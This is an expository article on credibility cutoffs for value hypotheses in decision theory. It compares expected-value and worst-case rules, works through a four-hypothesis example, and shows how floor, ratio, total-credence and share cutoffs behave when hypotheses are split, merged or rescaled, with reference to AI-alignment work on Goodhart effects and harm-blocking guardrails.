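# Credibility cutoffs and improbable hypotheses of catastrophic value

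## Choosing when it is uncertain what is valuable

A credibility cutoff is a rule for deciding which of several rival accounts of what is valuable are plausible enough to influence a choice. The need for one arises in decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person, institution or machine) ought to choose under uncertainty. Most decision theory deals with uncertainty about facts, such as whether a biology degree will lead a student to a good job or to unemployment and debt. The standard advice is to "choose the act with the highest expected utility" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*). This means rating each possible outcome, weighting the ratings by how probable the outcomes are, and choosing the act with the best average. The advice assumes that the agent can rate the outcomes, but an agent may be unsure of the ratings too. A planning authority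 may not know how much a wetland is worth compared with new housing. An engineer building a system to act on people's behalf may have several candidate descriptions of what those people want and no way to tell which one is right.

A value hypothesis is a possible account of what is valuable, precise enough to assign a number to every available action. Vᵢ(a) is the number that hypothesis Hᵢ assigns to action a. If the action's effects are uncertain, Vᵢ(a) is an average over them, so the only uncertainty left is about value. The agent's credence in Hᵢ, written pᵢ, is the probability the agent assigns to Hᵢ being correct, and the credences of all the hypotheses add up to 1. Statisticians call the credence a posterior once the agent has taken evidence into account.

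The expected-value rule is the standard advice carried over to this kind of uncertainty. For each action it computes

EV(a) = p₁V₁(a) + p₂V₂(a) + … + pₙVₙ(a)

and it selects the action with the highest result. The worst-case rule, which decision theorists also call maximin, needs an admitted set A first: the hypotheses that pass the cutoff. It then computes

W(a) = the lowest Vᵢ(a) among the hypotheses Hᵢ in A

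and selects the action for which this lowest value is highest. Once the agent has settled A, credences play no further part. A hypothesis with a credence of 0.03 counts for as much as one with a credence of 0.6, and a hypothesis just outside A counts for nothing. The simplest cutoff is a minimum credence, though there are other kinds. The expected-value rule can do without a cutoff, but an agent may still apply one before it averages.

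Both rules compare numbers from different hypotheses, so both need to assume a common scale, on which 10 points on one hypothesis can be compared with 10 points on another. Ordinary decision theory does not supply this scale, because a utility function is normally unique only up to positive affine transformations (Neth 2026, *Against Proxy Optimization*). We can multiply all its numbers by a positive constant and add another constant without changing the preferences it represents, much as we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit without changing the temperature.

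That freedom affects the two rules differently. Under the expected-value rule, multiplying one hypothesis's numbers by 100 has the same effect as making its credence 100 times larger relative to the others. Adding a constant to them raises every action's average equally, so it changes no choice. Either operation can change the worst-case rule's choices, because either can change which hypothesis gives an action its lowest number. In one model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) fix the scale by stipulating that the worst imaginable outcome is 0 and the best is 1. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong recommends rescaling every function before averaging, but concedes that each standard method introduces small distortions.

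### Why a designer might distrust the average

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neth examines Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 model of this effect. In the model, the world has a number of features, each with a lowest possible level, and raising any of them uses up limited resources. True value may depend on all of the features, but the proxy, a simplified stand-in for true value, depends on only some. Maximizing the proxy drives every feature it omits down to its lowest level. If an omitted feature were above that level, lowering it slightly would free resources to raise a feature that the proxy does count. The proxy would then increase, so it could not have been at its maximum.

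Neth illustrates this with happiness, x, and beauty, y, where true value is x + y and resources limit the world to states with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best attainable state has both at about 3.32, totalling roughly 6.64. An optimiser that counts only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, which is a loss if the world began with both features at 3 but a small gain if it began with both at 2. Neglecting a feature therefore does not always do harm, but on Neth's analysis it does when the feature matters enough that every attainable state with it at its minimum is worse than the present one.

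*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019) disputes Armstrong's argument that an agent no longer has a Goodhart problem once it accounts properly for all its uncertainty. An agent that spreads its credence over many proxies optimises a weighted average of them, and a weighted average of flawed value functions is also flawed. If optimising each one hard is dangerous, there is no obvious reason why optimising the average hard would be safe. Averaging gives the agent only a weak reason to hedge, since a moderate gain on many hypotheses can outweigh a terrible result on one.

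Demski's first-pass estimate is that the true value function needs a weight above one half to be sure of influencing the agent's choice. Suppose each hypothesis assigns actions a value from 0 to 1, and the true one has a credence of 0.4. An action worth 0 on the true hypothesis and 1 on all the others has an expected value of 0.6, while an action worth 1 on the true hypothesis and 0 on the others has an expected value of 0.4. If those are the only options, an agent that maximizes expected value chooses the first, which is worthless on the true hypothesis. If the credence were 0.6, it would choose the second. Credence determines how hypotheses trade off against each other, but it doesn't guarantee that each will be partly satisfied. For example, an agent that gives equal weight to paperclips and staples will make only whichever is more efficient to produce, rather than half of each.

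Demski grants that real cases should be better than this. Hypotheses that earn substantial credence have usually done so by fitting the same evidence, so they will agree about many actions, but mainly familiar ones on which people have given feedback. A powerful search will also consider unfamiliar plans, whose scores vary more, and may find one that scores very well on most hypotheses and very badly on one. The high scores then outweigh the low one in the average. A commenter objected that an uncertain agent would ask for guidance before acting on such a plan. Demski answered that asking has drawbacks too, and that at some point the agent will be left with hypotheses that no available evidence can separate. All of this also assumes that the true value function is on the list, which is the most favourable assumption for averaging.

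Armstrong replied that the one-half estimate holds only if true value is roughly linear in resources. If value collapses when a key ingredient is missing, an action that removes the ingredient loses so much value under the true hypothesis that its expected value drops noticeably, even if the agent gives that hypothesis only modest credence. Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) gives a worked model in which people care about 5 known variables and about 100 of another 1,000, but the agent does not know which 100. The agent has a budget of 1,000 units, with diminishing returns on each variable, and some of the unknown variables are "stiff" (they take 40 times as many units to raise).

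An agent that maximises the mean of the 5 known variables allocates 200 units to each and nothing to the rest. If it maximises the expected mean of all 105 variables that matter, it allocates something to the unknown ones but still leaves the stiff ones near zero. Armstrong then defines value as the minimum of the 105, so that one neglected variable makes the whole outcome bad. The agent then raises the known variables and the unknown ones that aren't stiff to the same level. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that none of them matters is under 2 per cent, and the agent in effect protects all 1,005. It is still maximising an expected value, and its caution comes entirely from the steep losses in the value function.

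Demski accepted that some further assumption of this kind could help, but was reluctant to rest the case on one about resources. The reply answers the claim that an average must neglect a minority hypothesis. But the designer must still specify the steep losses correctly, and a designer who could do that reliably would have less need of a mixture. *When Goodharting is optimal* adds a reason for concern about low credences. Learning methods tend to favour simple hypotheses, and an adequate account of human values is probably complicated, so the best hypothesis on the list may start with a lower credence because of its complexity. Armstrong regards preventing this penalty as the hardest of the conditions for trusting the average.

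*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with an objective fixed in advance brings about a catastrophe, unless that objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designers want. The proof covers objectives that average over the possible true ones. In the same model, random behaviour is safe and an agent of limited ability can be useful. Cross and colleagues show that in a finite world where no state counts as perfect, an error in the value of even one state allows for a proxy whose optimisation leads to the worst outcome, though they do not estimate how often this would happen. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), much depends on how common very large errors are, because when the gap between proxy and goal has a heavy enough tail, optimising the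 proxy further gives worse results on the goal.

The worst-case rule prevents out-voting, because no gain elsewhere can offset the lowest number. Armstrong (2021), in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, objects that it also discards what the agent knows about trade-offs. If one essential variable is already below zero, an agent that looks only at the minimum will let another fall from any height to just above zero for a tiny chance of repairing the first. More generally, Armstrong argues that any good reason for using a minimum is information about what can go wrong, which the designer could build into the average. Armstrong allows an exception in practice, because people may be so bad at writing down their trade-offs that the cruder rule is safer. A commenter suggested another exception for when an opponent lays mines where they will do the most damage, because the opponent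 is then trying to bring about the worst case.

Much of the objection's force comes from taking the minimum over every conceivable hypothesis. To keep the protection and avoid the paralysis, a designer has to exclude some hypotheses, and where the designer sets the cutoff then matters a great deal.

### Four hypotheses and three actions

Suppose an agent can take an ambitious action, take a modest one, or wait. It has four hypotheses about what is valuable, and we stipulate that they share a common scale.

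| Hypothesis | Credence | Ambitious | Modest | Waiting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| H1 | 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| H2 | 0.37 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| H3 | 0.029 | −1,000 | 40 | 0 |
| H4 | 0.001 | −100,000 | −100,000 | 0 |

H1 and H2 differ only in degree. H3 and H4 are warning hypotheses, which are low-credence hypotheses under which some action does grave harm. Under H3 the ambitious action does this harm, and under H4 any action other than waiting is a disaster. Waiting scores 0 under every hypothesis, so zero is the value of inaction. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses a similar reference point, the value that results when nobody deploys the agent. It defines performance below that value as harmful, and as catastrophic to the degree that it approaches the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences.

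The next table gives each action's lowest value and credence-weighted average as the admitted set grows, with the actions in the order ambitious, modest, waiting. The credences are not rescaled to add up to 1, since rescaling would multiply every average in a row by the same factor and would not change any choice.

| Admitted set | Lowest values | Worst-case choice | Averages | Expected-value choice |
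|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, H2 | 80; 50; 0 | Ambitious | 89.6; 54.5; 0 | Ambitious |
| H1, H2, H3 | −1,000; 40; 0 | Modest | 60.6; 55.7; 0 | Ambitious |
| H1, H2, H3, H4 | −100,000; −100,000; 0 | Waiting | −39.4; −44.3; 0 | Waiting |

Under the worst-case rule, the decision changes each time a lower cutoff admits another hypothesis. Only the cutoff differs between rows, while the world and the agent's credences stay the same.

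The rules disagree in the middle row, where H1 and H2 out-vote H3 as Demski described. The ambitious action loses 1,000 points on H3, but at a credence of 0.029 this lowers its average by only 29 points, which is not enough to cancel its lead. The margin is small, however. If the loss on H3 were greater than about 1,170 points, the average would favour the modest action, which is Armstrong's point about steep losses. Raising H3's credence from 2.9 to about 3.4 per cent would have the same effect.

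Steep losses also explain why H4 has so much influence on the choice. H4 lowers the average of each active option by 100 points, more than either can earn on the other three hypotheses combined. The expected-value rule would favor the ambitious action again only if H4's credence fell to about 0.0006. The worst-case rule would still choose to wait at any credence, as long as H4 stayed in the admitted set.

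The last row also depends heavily on the common scale. Dividing all of H4's numbers by 1,000 does not change its ranking of the actions, but with all four hypotheses admitted, the expected-value rule now selects the ambitious action, at 60.5 against 55.6. If 200,000 is instead added to H4's original numbers, the worst-case rule selects the modest action, because H4 no longer supplies the lowest value for any action.

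A cutoff at a credence of 0.01 would admit H3 and exclude H4. With the worst-case rule, the agent would then take the modest action, giving up 40 points on H1 and 30 on H2 to avoid a serious danger. That looks sensible, whereas waiting on account of H4 looks like fanaticism, which in philosophy means letting a hypothesis of arbitrarily small probability settle a choice because of how extreme it is. But we still need a reason to put the cutoff at 0.01, since a cutoff of 0.05 would exclude both H3 and H4, and one of 0.0005 would admit both. The size of the danger doesn't provide that reason. Weighted by credence, the ambitious action's harm is 100 points on H4 and 29 on H3, so the sensible-looking cutoff excludes the larger expected loss and keeps the smaller. Admitting H3 but not H4 would need some other justification.

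## Ways to set a cutoff, and why the counting of hypotheses matters

Writers on cautious agents and on learning have used at least three ways to set a cutoff besides a minimum credence. All four admit hypotheses in order from most to least credible, but they stop at different points. As in the example, let p₁ be the highest credence, p₂ the next highest and so on. Let Sₖ = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ be the combined credence of the top k hypotheses.

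### Four stopping rules

A fixed floor admits Hₖ if pₖ ≥ c, whatever the other credences are. A ratio cutoff admits Hₖ if pₖ ≥ r × p₁, where p₁ is the credence in the leading hypothesis. In *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, Kelly and Lin use a related odds-based rule, which Levi proposed in 1996, to decide when to accept a proposition based on its probability.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, set the cutoff by total credence instead. Their agent works down the ranking and stops at the smallest k for which Sₖ, the fraction of its credence held by the admitted hypotheses, exceeds β. They describe an agent with β = 0.95 as "95% pessimistic". Their hypotheses are world-models (accounts of how the environment responds to the agent's actions) rather than accounts of value, but the selection step uses only the credence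 of each hypothesis, so it can be applied to either.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses another rule in a guardrail, which blocks an action if any credible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. The rule admits Hₖ if pₖ ≥ α × Sₖ, meaning that the credence in Hₖ is at least a share α of the total credence in it and every hypothesis ranked above it. Going down the ranking, pₖ never rises and Sₖ never falls, so once one hypothesis fails, all the lower ones fail too.

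The next table gives the settings at which each cutoff rule leads to each decision in the example, if the agent then applies the worst-case rule. Settings stricter than those in the table admit only H1, and the agent still takes the ambitious action.

| Rule | H1, H2 admitted: ambitious | H1, H2, H3 admitted: modest | All admitted: waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor c | above 0.029, up to 0.37 | above 0.001, up to 0.029 | 0.001 or less |
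| Ratio r | above 0.048, up to 0.617 | above 0.0017, up to 0.048 | 0.0017 or less |
| Total β | from 0.60 to just under 0.97 | from 0.97 to just under 0.999 | 0.999 or more |
| Share α | above 0.029, up to 0.381 | above 0.001, up to 0.029 | 0.001 or less |

The choice of rule hardly matters here. A floor, ratio or share of 0.01 admits the same three hypotheses as a β of 0.99. The four rules also agree at 0.05 (with β at 0.95) and at 0.001 (with β at 0.999).

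The four rules give different results when credence is spread more thinly. Suppose the agent has 200 hypotheses with a credence of 0.005 each. At the same settings of 0.01 and 0.99, the floor admits none of them, the alpha rule 100, the beta rule 199 and the ratio rule all 200. Any hypothesis that passes a floor of c also passes an alpha of c, because Sₖ is never more than 1, a fact that Bengio and colleagues use in one of their proofs. Any hypothesis that passes the alpha rule also passes the ratio rule, because Sₖ is never less than p₁. A hypothesis that passes an alpha of c also passes a β of 1 − c, because once the top hypotheses hold more than 1 − c, the next one would need a credence above c to satisfy the alpha rule, and less than c remains.

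The floor sets the credence a hypothesis needs on its own. It admits at most 1/c hypotheses, but it may admit none, and then the worst-case rule cannot be applied. The ratio rule sets the credence a hypothesis needs relative to the leader's. It always admits at least one hypothesis, but it doesn't limit the total credence excluded. If the leader has a credence of 0.1 and 1,000 rivals have 0.0009 each, a ratio of 0.01 admits only the leader, although the agent is 90 per cent sure that the leader is wrong.

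The beta rule prevents this, because the excluded hypotheses always have a combined probability below 1 − β, however many there are. But it may include hypotheses that are individually very improbable if the total would fall short of β without them.

The alpha rule always admits a finite, nonempty set of hypotheses, but it can exclude a great deal of credence. In the case with 200 equal hypotheses, it drops half of them, and which half depends on the agent's arbitrary ordering. Something similar could occur in Bengio and colleagues' experiment, where the agent begins with equal credence in 1,024 theories. An alpha of 0.01 would admit the first 100 on the list. The beta rule has a milder version of the problem, since Cohen and Hutter also let the agent break ties arbitrarily. With 200 equal hypotheses it leaves out only one, but if that is the only warning hypothesis, the decision depends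 on the order of the list.

A ratio cutoff can also compare likelihoods instead of credences. A theory's likelihood is the probability it gave to the evidence that the agent went on to observe, so it measures fit to the data and leaves out how plausible the theory was beforehand. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, give such a rule to an economic agent that judges each plan by its worst expected result. The agent discards every theory whose likelihood is less than α times the best one, and it repeats the test after each new observation, so a discarded theory can return if later evidence favours it. (This α is a ratio, and has nothing to do with the share in Bengio and colleagues' rule.)

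The effect of a cutoff depends greatly on what is compared. In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) criticise a related rule called Alpha Cut, which discards members of a set of probability distributions. They imagine an agent with a ratio of 0.75 that starts out open to every view about a coin that in fact always lands heads. After one toss, the agent's probabilities for heads run from 0.75 to 1, and they still do after another 199 heads, because the rule always sets the lower limit at 0.75 times the upper one. An agent that applied the same ratio to the likelihood of the whole run of 200 would keep only biases towards heads above about 0.9986.

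### Splitting a hypothesis

All of these rules take the list of hypotheses as given. Suppose that under H3 the ambitious action destroys something irreplaceable, and a colleague points out ten things it might destroy. The agent can replace H3 with ten variants, each with a credence of 0.0029 and the same scores for the three actions as H3. The agent has learned nothing about what the actions are worth. If it averages over the whole list, the ten variants together lower the ambitious action's expected value by as much as H3 did, but if it uses a cutoff, the result can change. The next table shows what an agent does under the worst-case rule for several ways of listing the same beliefs.

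| List of hypotheses | Floor 0.01 | Ratio 0.01 | β = 0.99 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | Modest | Modest | Modest | Modest |
| H3 as 10 variants | Ambitious | Ambitious | Modest | Ambitious |
| H3 as 30 variants | Ambitious | Ambitious | Waiting | Ambitious |
| H1 and H2 as 97 variants | Modest | Waiting | Modest | Modest |

With ten variants, each has a credence of 0.0029, which is below a floor of 0.01. Each also fails the alpha rule, because 0.0029 is only about 0.3 per cent of the total credence in hypotheses at least as probable, and the ratio rule, which requires 0.006. Under any of these three rules, the danger is left out of the calculation and the agent takes the ambitious action. Under the beta rule, hypotheses are added until their total credence passes 0.99, so some variants must be included because H1 and H2 total only 0.97. Seven variants bring the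 total to 0.9903, and one would have been enough to keep the agent from taking the ambitious action.

The beta rule fails in the opposite direction when a rival hypothesis with 29 times H4's credence is split into thirty variants. Each variant has a credence of about 0.00097, slightly below H4's 0.001, so H4 moves up to third place. To reach a total credence of 0.99, the rule now admits H4 and 20 of the 30 variants. The agent therefore waits, even though H4 is no more credible than before.

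In the last row, the agent instead divides the favourites, H1 into 60 variants and H2 into 37, each with a credence of 0.01. H3 then has the highest credence, 0.029, so a ratio of 0.01 requires a credence of only 0.00029, which H4 easily exceeds. The other rules are unaffected here, although a floor would also exclude the favourites if the agent divided them further.

Combining hypotheses can be just as disruptive. The ambitious action does grave harm under both H3 and H4, so an agent might enter them as a single hypothesis with a credence of 0.03. The natural score for a combined hypothesis is the credence-weighted average of its parts' scores, since this leaves every action's expected value unchanged. Under the combined hypothesis, the ambitious action scores −4,300, the modest one about −3,295 and waiting 0. This hypothesis passes all four rules at the settings in the table, so the agent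 waits. If the agent instead combines H1, H2 and H3, the loss on H3 is outweighed, and the ambitious action averages about 60.7 against 55.7 for the modest one. A floor of 0.01 still excludes H4, so the agent takes the ambitious action.

Under the worst-case rule, the agent averages the values within each entry on its list of hypotheses and takes the minimum across entries. If it combines all the hypotheses into one entry, this becomes the expected-value rule. So how an agent groups its hypotheses affects how cautious it is, even before it chooses a cutoff.

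Duplicates also arise unintentionally. In Bengio and colleagues' experiment, each theory corresponds to a ten-digit string of zeros and ones, and different strings can predict exactly the same rewards. Their theorem for this setting allows for duplicates, but the alpha rule is still applied to each copy separately, based on that copy's share of the credence.

### The same objection for outcomes and for moral theories

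Philosophers have raised a parallel objection to ignoring improbable outcomes, a policy that Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a lottery that pays K dollars, where K is a whole number picked at random between −1 and some very large N. The lottery is clearly worth playing, but if N is large enough, every prize has a probability below the threshold, and an agent that ignores such prizes has nothing left to evaluate. A credibility floor that excludes each of the 200 equal hypotheses has the same problem.

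Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, add a case in which the threshold gives an answer, but the answer depends on how the outcomes are described. Suppose someone offers you a one-half chance of ten years of happy life. If "ten years of happy life" counts as one outcome, it easily passes the threshold and you should accept. But those years could go in many slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If you count each way as a separate outcome and ignore them all, you should be indifferent to the offer, which is plainly wrong.

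A defender of the policy could ignore improbable outcomes only until their combined probability reaches the threshold. Pruss points out that this leaves the theory badly underspecified, because all the prizes in the lottery are equally probable and nothing determines which ones to drop. The beta rule does specify an order, dropping the least credible hypotheses first, but splitting hypotheses changes that order. Pruss instead trims the outcomes at both ends of the range of value, and Beckstead and Thomas formulate a similar view, tail discounting. These proposals avoid the counting problem because describing outcomes more finely does not change their order by value.

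In moral philosophy the dispute concerns a rule called My Favourite Theory, under which an agent who is unsure between moral theories acts on the most credible one. This is the strictest possible cutoff, and it is equivalent to a ratio or an alpha of 1 when no theories tie for first place. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a Kantian theory. If they distinguish two versions of utilitarianism and give each 0.3, the Kantian theory becomes their favourite.

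Gustafsson and Torpman defended the rule in 2014 by proposing that two theories count as one if the agent is certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different acts. This merges theories whose differences have no practical effect. But most theories disagree about some situation that an agent might face, so many still count as separate, each with a small credence, and the agent may end up following a theory despite being almost certain that it is false.

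### A continuum of hypotheses

Value hypotheses can form a continuum rather than a list. If value is a weighted sum of happiness and beauty, happiness may carry any share θ of the weight between 0 and 1, and each share is a different hypothesis. When credence is spread smoothly over this interval, each exact value of θ has probability zero. No hypothesis then meets a floor above zero, all hypotheses have equal credence, and the credences in any list of single values sum to zero, so they never reach β.

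Dropping the cutoff does not help. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey of agents that learn by trial and error, considers planning for the worst model that the evidence still allows. It calls this criterion "useless" when the agent starts from a Dirichlet prior, a standard way of spreading credence over unknown probabilities, because no amount of data then excludes any model completely.

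The usual remedy is to work with probability density, which is probability per unit of the scale. A highest-density region, the continuous version of the beta rule, contains all the values whose density exceeds some level, with the level set so that the region holds a required share of the credence. But density depends on the scale, and stretching part of the scale lowers the density there.

Druilhet and Marin (2007), in *Invariant HPD credible sets and MAP estimators*, show the effect with an unknown chance of success θ. All values of θ are equally likely at first. After the statistician observes one success, the density of θ is 2θ, so the probability that θ lies below t is t². They compare three scales: θ itself, the odds θ/(1 − θ), and the logarithm of the odds. If θ is instead the weight on happiness, with the same density, the scales are different ways of stating the same opinion. "Happiness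 carries two-thirds of the weight" and "happiness matters twice as much as beauty" are the same hypothesis, stated first as a share and then as odds.

| Scale | Value of θ at the highest density | Values of θ in the 95% region |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share | 1 | 0.224 to 1 |
| Log-odds | 2/3 | 0.134 to 0.984 |
| Odds | 1/3 | 0.0006 to 0.975 |

Suppose an action is disastrous if happiness carries less than a fifth of the weight, and harmless otherwise. The agent has a credence of 4 per cent that happiness carries so little weight, and it applies a worst-case rule to a region holding exactly 95 per cent of its credence. If it expresses the weight as a share, the region begins at 0.224, so the agent ignores the disaster. If it expresses the same credences in odds or log-odds, the region includes some weights at which the action is disastrous, so the agent avoids the action.

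Planners who need an admitted set usually choose it by convention. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes one method that places a few points around the average of the posterior, spaced in proportion to its variance. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) constructs the smallest set around the average that holds the required credence, and the agent then plans for the worst case in that set. Such conventions are workable when the unknowns are the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which have a familiar scale, but weights on different values don't obviously have one.

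Two groups of statisticians have proposed regions that stay the same under any smooth change of scale. Druilhet and Marin measure length by the Jeffreys measure, which depends on how informative the data are about θ at each point. In their example the peak moves to 3/4 and stays there on all three scales. The measure comes from a model of how the data arise, so an agent would need such a model of the evidence about value before it could use the method. Druilhet and Marin also note that the measure does not exist in many irregular problems.

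Evans and Jang (2024), in *Relative belief inferences from decision theory*, divide the density after the evidence by the density before it. A change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. In the example the ratio is 2θ, so the evidence favours every θ above one half and counts against every θ below it. Ranking hypotheses by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood.

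Because of the same cancellation, splitting a hypothesis does not change whether it passes a likelihood cutoff. If H3 becomes ten variants that fit the evidence equally well, each has a tenth of H3's credence both before and after the evidence, and each has H3's likelihood. Epstein and Schneider's kind of test would therefore admit all ten or none. The weakness of such a test is that it ignores prior plausibility, so a far-fetched hypothesis passes if it fits the evidence as well as the others do. As Demski pointed out, an agent may be left with value hypotheses that no available evidence can separate. If H1 to H4 are such hypotheses, they all have the same likelihood, so every setting of the cutoff admits H4 and the agent waits.

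### Merging alike hypotheses, or fixing the list in advance

An agent that prefers to keep its credences could try to repair the list of hypotheses, for example by merging those that rank the available actions in the same way. This works for the simple cases. The thirty variants of H3 all put the modest action first, waiting second and the ambitious action last, so they merge back into one hypothesis with a credence of 0.029. H1 and H2 also merge, which doesn't change the choice at the settings used here.

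Whether two hypotheses count as alike now depends on which actions are available. Suppose we add a fourth action that scores lower than the modest one on every hypothesis, so neither the expected-value rule nor the worst-case rule would ever choose it. It ranks above waiting on ten of the thirty variants, between waiting and the ambitious action on another ten, and last on the remaining ten. The variants now form three groups, each with a credence of about 0.0097. All three fail both a floor of 0.01 and an alpha of 0.01, so the agent switches from the modest action to the ambitious one because we added an action it would never take. Comparing rankings over every conceivable action would prevent this, but then hardly any two hypotheses would count as alike.

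Rankings also leave out the size of the scores, which the worst-case rule uses. The ambitious action could score −10 on one hypothesis and −1,000,000 on another, and both could rank the actions exactly as H3 does. An agent could merge only hypotheses with identical scores, but then two variants that differ only by a score of −1,000 versus −1,001 would count as separate hypotheses. Somebody therefore has to choose how large a difference in scores to ignore.

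We can choose openly how to divide all the possibilities into separate hypotheses by fixing this partition in advance. Evans and Jang recommend something similar for continuous quantities. The statistician decides on the smallest difference that matters in the application, divides the scale into intervals of that width and treats each interval as one hypothesis. They argue that such a width always exists because measurements have finite accuracy.

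When the hypotheses concern the weight on happiness, the width of the intervals affects some rules greatly and others little. If the intervals are 0.1 wide, a floor of 0.05 admits every share from 0.2 upwards. At a width of 0.05 it admits only shares of at least 0.5, and at 0.025 it admits nothing. A beta of 0.95 admits every share from 0.2 upwards at all three widths. As the intervals shrink further, the beta and ratio rules settle on definite regions, which still depend on whether the agent uses shares or odds. The alpha rule's region shrinks towards the single most credible interval. We therefore learn little from a floor or an alpha of 0.01 unless we know which partition it applies to.

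A fixed partition need not interfere with learning. The agent can keep as many detailed hypotheses as it likes, update them separately, and add up the credences within each part of the partition only when it applies the cutoff. Nobody can then change the decision by dividing an unwelcome hypothesis into thirty pieces. But someone still has to choose the partition, and the reason Evans and Jang give for a particular width does not apply well to value. No instrument measures the weight on happiness to a known accuracy, and a difference of 0.01 in that weight may be negligible in one decision and decisive in another. The designer must also decide whether H3 belongs in its own category or with H4, and in the example that choice determines whether the agent acts at all.

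Random sampling needs no partition. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes planners that draw a finite number of models from the posterior and prepare for the worst of them. The chance of drawing some variant of H3 depends only on their combined credence, so neither the number of variants nor a change of scale affects it. But the agent's choice now depends on luck. With 100 draws from the example, it takes the modest action about 86 per cent of the time, waits about 10 per cent of the time and takes the ambitious action the remaining 5 per cent or so. The number of draws also acts as a cutoff. With 1,000 draws, H4 is drawn at least once about 63 per cent of the time, and the agent then always waits.

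## What is lost when a hypothesis of grave harm is excluded

With a floor of 0.05, the agent in the example leaves out H3 and takes the ambitious action. It would do the same if H3 gave that action a score of −1,000,000 instead of −1,000, because a hypothesis that fails the cutoff has no effect on the choice.

### The excluded loss

The legal scholar Matthew Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, works out what a decision-maker drops by ignoring an improbable outcome, and the same algebra applies to a value hypothesis. Let H be a hypothesis with credence p, and let R(a) be the average score of action a on all the other hypotheses, with their credences rescaled to add up to 1. Then

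EV(a) = p × V_H(a) + (1 − p) × R(a)

An agent that ignores H uses R(a) alone, so it overrates an action a by p × (R(a) − V_H(a)). Adler points out that the value expected if an outcome occurs does not depend on its probability. A small p therefore keeps the error small only if the harm is limited. Setting H4 aside, ignoring H3 overrates the ambitious action by about 32 points. If the action's value under H3 were −1,000,000, the error would be about 29,000 points.

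An agent that follows the worst-case rule never calculates this average. The average still measures what is lost by excluding the hypothesis, because it is based on the agent's own credences and scores.

The loss is bounded only if the possible harm is bounded. If every score lies between L and U, leaving out hypotheses with a combined credence of q can change an action's average score by at most q × (U − L). Values in Cohen and Hutter's model run from 0 to 1, and the beta rule keeps q below 1 − β, so with β at 0.99 the error is less than 0.01. A minimum credence for each hypothesis does not guarantee a small q, because many hypotheses can fall below the minimum at once.

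Limiting how bad an outcome can score has awkward consequences, though. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes a gamble on a fair coin that produces many unhappy lives on heads and gives one person a lollipop on tails. A second gamble produces far more unhappy lives on heads and gives two people lollipops on tails. If many unhappy lives already score close to the minimum, adding more barely lowers the score, and the extra lollipop can make up for them. The limit caps the loss from excluding a hypothesis only by giving almost no weight to additional harm beyond a certain point.

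### When evidence cannot help

An agent might exclude H3 for now and expect to admit it later if the evidence supports it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, shows when this will fail. For evidence e,

P(H3 | e) / P(H1 | e) = [P(H3) / P(H1)] × [P(e | H3) / P(e | H1)]

The new odds between two hypotheses are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under one to its probability under the other. If H1 and H3 predict the same observations until someone takes the ambitious action, that ratio is 1 for everything the agent can observe beforehand, and the odds stay at 0.029 to 0.60, or about 1 to 21.

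Evidence can still count against H2 and H4, but H1 and H3 then gain in the same proportion, so the odds between them stay at their starting value. Even if H2 and H4 were ruled out completely, H3's credence would rise only to 0.029/0.629, or about 0.046. A floor of 0.05 and a ratio cutoff of 0.05 therefore both exclude H3 for as long as nobody takes the ambitious action.

Those starting odds tend to be poor for hypotheses of grave harm. Such a hypothesis is often a favoured hypothesis plus an exception, and the exception makes it longer, so the preference for simplicity that worried Armstrong counts against it. If a learning method halves a hypothesis's credence for each additional binary digit in its description, a hypothesis with a seven-digit exception starts with 1/128 of the credence it would have without the exception. A ratio cutoff of 0.01 excludes it from the start, and observations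 that both versions predict equally well will not bring it back.

Taking the ambitious action might show which hypothesis is right, but too late if the harm is irreversible. It may also show nothing, because two value hypotheses can agree on everything that will happen and disagree only about how bad it is. Asking people is safer, but Cohen and Hutter observe that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to a critical failure. If people cannot see the danger, they will approve the plan whichever hypothesis is right, so their approval does not change the odds of either.

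Constant odds can also keep a hypothesis of grave harm above the cutoff if it starts there, because harmless experience does not lower its credence relative to the favoured hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter rely on this to prove their safety guarantee.

### Which small risks add up

If an agent takes 200 independent risks of 0.5 per cent each, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Suppose instead that its 200 decisions are all harmful if one value hypothesis is right, and that its credence in that hypothesis is 0.5 per cent. If nothing the agent observes bears on the hypothesis, the chance that it has done any harm is still 0.5 per cent after the last decision.

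Kosonen makes this point about Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for money and promises to use magic to provide an enormous reward in return. However many people pay, the chance that any of them gets the reward stays tiny, because every reward depends on the mugger having magical powers.

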